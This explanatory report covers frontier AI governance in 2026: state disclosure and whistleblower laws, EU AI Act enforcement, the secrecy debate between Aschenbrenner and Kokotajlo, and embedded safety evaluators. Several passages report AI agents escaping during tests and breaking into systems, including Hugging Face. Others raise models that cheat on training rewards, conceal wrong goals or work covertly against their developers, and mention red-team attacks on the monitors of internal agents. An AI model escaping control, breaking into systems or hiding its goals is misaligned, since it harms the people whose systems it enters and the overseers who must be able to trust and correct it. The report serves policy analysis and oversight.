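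Illinois will have a better check from 2028, when each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither California nor New York requires this, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor may see unredacted documents and anything else reasonably necessary, although the company can forbid note-taking and insist that the auditor read the documents on its premises. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The audit covers the duty to send summaries of internal risk, so the auditor could compare a summary with the tests behind it. That would partly answer Kwon and Casper's objection that nobody independent verifies these summaries. But the company chooses the auditor, who checks whether it obeyed the law and followed its own framework, so a company could pass by following a weak framework.

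### What employees may disclose

An employee may know that a summary is misleading long before an auditor does. In 2024, current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, they complained that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity". Daniel Kokotajlo's dispute with OpenAI that year over its non-disparagement terms illustrates the problem.

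SB 53 partly fills this gap. It protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The company may not use a contract to stop the employee from telling the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with authority to investigate, and may not punish the employee for doing so. If a dismissed employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

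These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The protections also do not cover disclosures to newspapers or the public. SB 53 would let a safety researcher warn the attorney general despite a contract like Kokotajlo's, but it does not expressly void a promise not to criticise the company in public.

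Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, update the employee on the investigation each month, and share the reports with directors every quarter. If a report accuses a director, the company does not have to show it to that director. SB 53 and the Illinois act both contain these provisions, although Davis Wright Tremaine describes the Illinois ones as going beyond California's approach. California's protection is stronger in that, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini points out, SB 53 lets covered employees sue over retaliation and recover their legal fees, whereas the Illinois act expressly creates no private right to sue. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions.

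The European Commission has opened a channel through which technology workers can confidentially report illegal conduct. It can also interview a company's staff during an investigation, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. The channel is for breaches of the AI Act, which sounds like the limit criticized in the 2024 letter. But the act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, so a company that ignores such a risk may well be breaking it.

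Besides legal protection like that in the pending federal bill, CSET has proposed a secure line for employees to tell a government body such as CAISI when their companies break their stated commitments or threaten national security. It also suggested paying whistleblowers, since reporting an employer can damage a career.

Employees with classified knowledge can report problems to fewer people. Federal law overrides SB 53, as does any federal contract that strictly conflicts with it, and the act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government. An engineer who learns on a classified network that a model misreads intercepted messages therefore cannot rely on SB 53 to take the details to California's attorney general. Depending on the secret, she might be allowed to tell a cleared superior or an agency's inspector general. She could still report an unclassified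 part of the problem to the attorney general, such as her company's failure to run a test its framework requires, if she could describe it without revealing the rest.

### European enforcement

The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to, among other things, keep technical documentation and publish a summary of its training data, like the one for GPT-6 Astra. Providers of the most capable models must also test them for weaknesses, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Providers can show compliance by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that the code is voluntary and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it, but signing does not exempt a company from the law.

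According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), California requires developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, while the EU requires them to make similar disclosures directly to regulators. European officials can therefore learn much more than the European public.

The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026 and first used them on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of formal requests for information. In one set, the office asked developers about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models already on the market. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other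 set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. A company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine, and if the information is insufficient, the office can evaluate the model itself.

On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about their escaped agents. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Virkkunen confirmed in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the companies had already been filing incident reports. But the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She thought the companies sometimes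 did not know what their agents were doing.

A duty to report covers only what a company has noticed, and Anthropic took months to notice its fourth break-in. The European Commission is therefore right to ask how companies monitor their models as well as what they have found. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building its own secure test environments to avoid relying on developers' statements.

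In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies, perhaps that month or in January. Officially, the Commission had only asked for information and was still assessing the replies. The outcome of such a case is uncertain. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers contest the act's reach. The act has exemptions for research, and the agents escaped during tests, some of them on unreleased models. Bloomberg's sources thought the Commission could still treat the escapes as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the companies won this argument, the EU would have much less power to ask about models before release, when outsiders know least about them.

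### The industry's objections

Technology companies have objected to parts of these laws. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists the trade group TechNet among those that opposed SB 53 unless the legislature amended it. The main objections concern trade secrets, security and conflicting rules.

The trade secret objection is weak for incident reports. California's form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. A rival could learn little about training methods from that. The objection is stronger for the Illinois audits, since an auditor may read documents that a competitor would want. Anthropic and others raised concerns about the audits. According to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, lawmakers responded by clarifying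 the auditors' qualifications and the protocols for protecting proprietary information.

Security is a better reason to withhold a report, at least for a time. An account of how a model escaped could help someone repeat the escape, and the California legislature accepted that publication could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. But the act's exemption from public records law has no expiry date, so an incident report can stay secret long after the company has repaired the flaw. By contrast, the American physicists who withheld their fission papers in 1940 saw many of them in print by 1946. CSET sees a case for letting a government body handle information about dangerous capabilities and incidents, partly because officials may need time to prepare, but it warns that too much government secrecy could cause mistrust and misunderstanding between countries.

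Companies also complain about having to follow different rules in each state. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, accepted part of this criticism when she signed the first RAISE Act in December 2025, objecting that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that amendments signed in March aligned the act with California's law. The three state laws now have nearly identical definitions, and OpenAI supports them as the basis of a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

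The remaining differences between the state laws are manageable. A developer that reports every critical safety incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. If the federal government adopts a reporting rule at least as strict, each state can accept compliance with that rule instead, though Illinois would do so only if the rule also required independent audits.

No federal rule required AI developers to make these disclosures when the states passed their laws, and the White House had tried to restrain the states. Government Technology reported that an executive order issued around the time New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act threatened the broadband funding of states that did not comply with its limits on AI regulation.

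On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". Illinois law also requires an outside auditor, but it specifies what the auditor may see and what the company must publish, and it sets a penalty of up to $1 million for skipping the audit. A company that abandons the accord would risk only its reputation and the president's displeasure. Since the June order against Anthropic, however, companies may fear his displeasure more than a fine.

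## Proposals for secret AI development and the case against it

The state laws and the White House accord let a company keep its newest models private, as long as it tells certain outsiders something about them. Two former OpenAI researchers have criticized this arrangement for opposite reasons. Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks AI companies guard their secrets far too loosely. Daniel Kokotajlo fears that they will hide their most powerful systems from nearly everyone who could spot a mistake.

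### Locking down the laboratories

In June 2024 Aschenbrenner published "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of his essay series Situational Awareness. He thought that by about 2027 companies might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. He expected its successors to decide military competition between states.

Aschenbrenner most feared the theft of a model just able to do AI research. China could use the stolen model to develop a better one and catch up, however far behind it had been. But he considered protecting training methods more urgent. A stolen GPT-4 would not have helped China much without the methods for building better models, which American companies were already developing. He estimated that better methods made the same computing power about three times as productive each year. Keeping them secret for several years could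 therefore give as much advantage as having 10 to 100 times more computing power.

He wrote that thousands of people had access to these secrets, with hardly any background checks. He cited a US indictment of a Google employee who allegedly pasted code into Apple's Notes app, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his own account.

Aschenbrenner thought companies could stop ordinary industrial spying themselves. Some trading firms protect secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation, and perhaps only dozens of people need the full details of any one AI breakthrough. A determined state is much harder to keep out, so he wanted data centres with no outside connection, researchers with security clearances working in rooms built for classified material, and regular test attacks by the NSA. A security expert had told him that China could probably still steal the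 weights from a private company if it made this its top priority, and that only something like a government project could bring the chance below 10%.

He also argues that a longer lead would make development safer, because a country that is a year or two ahead, rather than a month or two, can pause for six months to check a dangerous system.

His forecasts have had mixed results. He predicted that American companies would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, that is, by June 2026. This is hard to check, because a company may never notice a skilful theft. But at least one breakthrough quickly became public. In September 2024 OpenAI showed o1, its first model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a comparable model and a paper describing its training. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training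 on answers from OpenAI's models, but whether or not it had, the paper showed other laboratories how to train a similar model.

Aschenbrenner also expected the best American models to pull far ahead of open ones, whose weights anyone can download, unless the secrets leaked. Epoch AI has since estimated that open models trail by only about four months. He was right that the leading companies would continue to publish less about their methods. His forecast of AGI by about 2027 is still unresolved, and the government has not taken over the laboratories.

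Security has improved somewhat. According to Aschenbrenner, Google DeepMind put itself at the bottom of its own security scale in 2024. Delaney and Acharya report that by 2025 Google claimed level two for its Gemini 2.5 model on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, where level five is meant to stop the most capable states. They also report that in July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models.

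### Kokotajlo's objection

Kokotajlo replied to this kind of thinking in April 2025 with the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He guessed that companies usually announced a new capability three to nine months after it first existed. He expected the delay to grow once models could speed up research, because a company's leaders would fear a public backlash, faster rivals and attempts to shut them down.

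During that time, a few dozen people would have to find out whether the system was aligned, meaning that it had the goals its developers intended. A similarly small group of company leaders and selected officials would decide which of their warnings to act on. Suppose the engineers propose a redesign that would make the model's reasoning readable, but would take months and weaken the model. The leaders may want to believe the model is fine as it is, and nobody outside the company would know the question had come up. Kokotajlo compares this with rocketry, where SpaceX's new rockets still blow up despite well-tested laws of physics and detailed simulations. AI developers have no comparable theory, and a model with the wrong goals might conceal them.

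He doesn't think informing the White House would solve the problem. A company's leaders would want the president on their side so that he would see a whistleblower as a traitor. Officials would also hesitate to consult many outside experts, since each could leak. Even if the system worked as intended, a few executives and officials would control it, and they could use it to stay in power.

Kokotajlo had once favoured secrecy because he believed announcements would make rivals race harder. By 2025 he thought they were already racing about as hard as they could. He also expected China to find out anyway, much as Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did.

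Kokotajlo would still keep the weights secret, but he wants companies to publish their internal models' test scores and a safety case, a document arguing that the models do not endanger the public. Employees could criticise the safety case in public without asking permission. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to every model in internal use. He estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower into checking the models. He concedes that dangerous people would learn some things sooner, but considers this harm smaller than project leaders would claim.

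The review of the Hugging Face attack supports part of his case, since three outsiders corrected OpenAI's account of why its agents had broken in. But they used internal records, which most of his 10,000 researchers would not have. His claim that rivals will find out anyway is more convincing for China, which has intelligence services, than for a competing American company. That company could learn from a published test score which line of research is worth funding.

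### Where they part

Aschenbrenner's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AGI may arrive within a few years, and its successors would decide military competition.
2. A rival that steals the weights or the main methods loses most of its disadvantage.
3. A lead of a year or two leaves time to make such systems safe, and a lead of a month or two does not.
4. Strict secrecy, eventually with government help, can preserve the longer lead.
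5. Companies should therefore lock down their laboratories, even if this slows their research.

Kokotajlo's can be put this way:

1. AGI may arrive before 2030.
2. Nobody can yet reliably tell whether such a system has the intended goals, so serious mistakes are likely.
3. Secrecy leaves very few people to find those mistakes, and gives their leaders power that nobody else can check.
4. Secrecy would not hold back the main rivals much.
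5. The public should therefore know what the systems can do, and outside scientists should be able to study them.

Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo disagree about whether secrecy can preserve a long lead over the main rival. If it can't, Kokotajlo could accept the rest of Aschenbrenner's argument and still reject its conclusion. They agree that model weights could be stolen. Kokotajlo told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that it was "quite plausible" that China would steal them from a leading American company.

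They are also mostly concerned with different information, Aschenbrenner with methods and weights and Kokotajlo with capabilities and safety arguments. A company could hide how it trained a model and still publish what the model can do. The two aims conflict more over who gets access to the work and the model. If every researcher needs a clearance and knows only her own part of the work, fewer colleagues can find her mistakes. If thousands of outsiders can query a model, some may give its answers to a rival as training data.

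### What a four-month lead is worth

The value of keeping a method secret depends on how soon a rival would have found it alone. Suppose the rival would discover it *d* months after the first company, or steal it after *s* months if security is poor. It gets the method at whichever date comes first. Perfect security removes the theft and so delays the rival by

max(0, *d* − *s*) months.

| Rival's own discovery (*d*) | Theft under poor security (*s*) | Delay from perfect security |
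|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 month | 3 months |
| 4 months | 6 months | None |
| 24 months | 1 month | 23 months |
| 24 months | 6 months | 18 months |

The first two rows treat Epoch AI's four months as the time a rival needs to discover a method alone. Even perfect security would then delay the rival by at most three months if a thief would have needed one month. At Aschenbrenner's rate of progress, half an order of magnitude a year, a four-month lead in methods is equivalent to having about 1.5 times as much computing power (10^(0.5 × 4/12)), and a tenfold advantage would require a two-year lead.

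Security measures can also slow research. Aschenbrenner discusses measures that slow it by 10%, which would mean losing 1.2 months of progress a year. If the rival kept working at the same speed, this slowdown would cancel out a three-month gain in two and a half years. The same slowdown would be trivial against a rival that needed two years for each discovery.

But Epoch AI's estimate does not measure how fast anyone discovers methods independently. Open developers read published papers, hire from other companies, and may train on the leading models' answers or use stolen secrets. Aschenbrenner could therefore reply that the lag is short because security is bad, and that *d* is much longer. The estimate also compares only released models. If the leading companies hold a model back for three to nine months, as Kokotajlo guessed, and open developers release theirs at once, the gap to the best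 internal model is seven to thirteen months.

Rivals could also take years to find one particular breakthrough, even if the average is much shorter. If AI systems begin to do most AI research, much more could happen in four months than happens now.

The calculation does not apply to weights. A rival can rediscover a method, but to get a comparable model it has to pay for its own training run unless it steals the weights. Delaney and Acharya put the cost of a leading run in 2025 at nearly $1 billion. The numbers therefore support protecting weights much more clearly than hiding methods from people who could check them.

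### Telling some people

Delaney and Acharya want to protect unreleased models from theft and show them to the government. Companies would have to tell the government about their most capable internal models, how they use them, and how they secure them. CAISI would test models earlier in development, and key staff might need clearances. Delaney and Acharya don't expect the market to produce enough security, because a company bears the full cost of protecting its models while everyone else shares the benefit. They would also give defenders the months before release to repair their systems, which is roughly what Anthropic's Project Glasswing did the following year.

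Scientists and voters would still see little under this proposal. It also relies on officials to notice problems and act on them, and CAISI is small for that job. Kokotajlo's warning about a president who sides with the company applies to any scheme that informs only the executive branch.

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose that developers disclose a model's architecture, data, computing power and training objectives only to the government. Developers would report test results, incidents, near misses and safeguards to the government, other developers, and independent experts able to keep the information secure. A developer would receive such reports only if it contributed its own. Reports to other developers and experts could omit the company's name to protect its reputation, though readers might still guess it.

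This is a sensible way to keep commercial secrets from competitors, but it could also keep them from learning what caused a problem. If a model cheats because of what its developer rewarded in training, other developers would read about the cheating and the safeguards, but only officials would receive the description of the reward. The public would receive none of this information. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. They also worry that a duty to report test results could discourage thorough testing, and suggest protecting companies from liability for what they report.

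RAND's proposals are about whether a laboratory is secure against thieves. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven sets of security rules in American industries, including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and designed three for AI:

- **Legal standards for every high-risk developer.** Inspectors would visit, and government hackers would test the defences. The authors rate the security as high and the burden as heavy.
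- **Authorisation to sell to the government.** An outside assessor would check companies that want federal customers. Strict rules might drive some of them away, so the authors expect medium security.
- **Certification by an industry group.** This would cost companies least of the three, but the members would write the rules and could decline to join. The authors expect medium to low security.

A fourth option is self-regulation with government advice, which they expect to help only in some areas. Only the legal standards could plausibly keep out the states Aschenbrenner worries about.

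Under the legal standards and the industry scheme, the public could learn which companies had failed to comply. But a company could pass every security inspection while running a model with the wrong goals, and its good security would make that model harder for outsiders to examine.

### The embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators work inside a company but for another organisation. They can examine secret material and tell the public their conclusions without publishing the material itself. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to give such evaluators the same access as an employee, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. In June, according to The Decoder, Amodei had gone further and called for compulsory testing by qualified third parties and a government agency able to block a dangerous model.

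The two companies then bargained over what evaluators could publish. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both sought significant control over publication because they feared losing trade secrets. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. OpenAI followed on 16 November with an announcement covering four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

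| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Conversations with staff | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague | Approved employees; OpenAI must know before a substantive talk with anyone else |
| Withheld | Customer data, legal advice, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for security, technical or intellectual property reasons |
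| Publication | No veto; the company can remove narrow, predefined kinds of information | Two reports; the company can remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Right to criticise the cuts | Yes, without revealing what they removed | Yes, by explaining how they affect the conclusions |

Anthropic has kept most of its promise. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the main exception is architecture, which the company withholds because evaluators may also work for other companies. The six evaluators also work separately from the rest of METR, and even colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what they do. Other evaluators get less, and SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks, needs the company's approval to publish.

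Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the government examiners who work inside large banks. But bank examiners have legal powers and the bank does not choose them, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

OpenAI has kept less of its promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of employee-level access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

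The rule on conversations matters most when an employee knows something that isn't in the files. Suppose an approved engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps from the system's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions. An engineer not on the approved list would have to speak up knowing that OpenAI would hear of the contact before it happened.

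In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators but agrees that it does not meet Altman's pledge. He points out that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher, though the magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI. The article notes that OpenAI has admitted METR's work there will be narrower than METR had proposed.

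The tasks are still substantial. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will look for evidence that training rewarded models for working covertly against their developers, and that models have tried to do this when used internally. Goodfire will help find faults during training, but writes mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

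Earlier work suggests that people with such access can find real faults. In March one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new weaknesses. A similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, published on 22 October, also turned up weaknesses. METR lists both exercises, along with two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, but it was already reviewing such reports in 2025, long before it had a team inside the company. METR presented none of its publications up to 5 November as the embedded team's work.

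Six evaluators are also far fewer than the 10,000 researchers Kokotajlo had in mind, and by Aschenbrenner's reasoning each one is another target for spies. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. If Apollo's four months began with OpenAI's announcement, they will end in March 2027.
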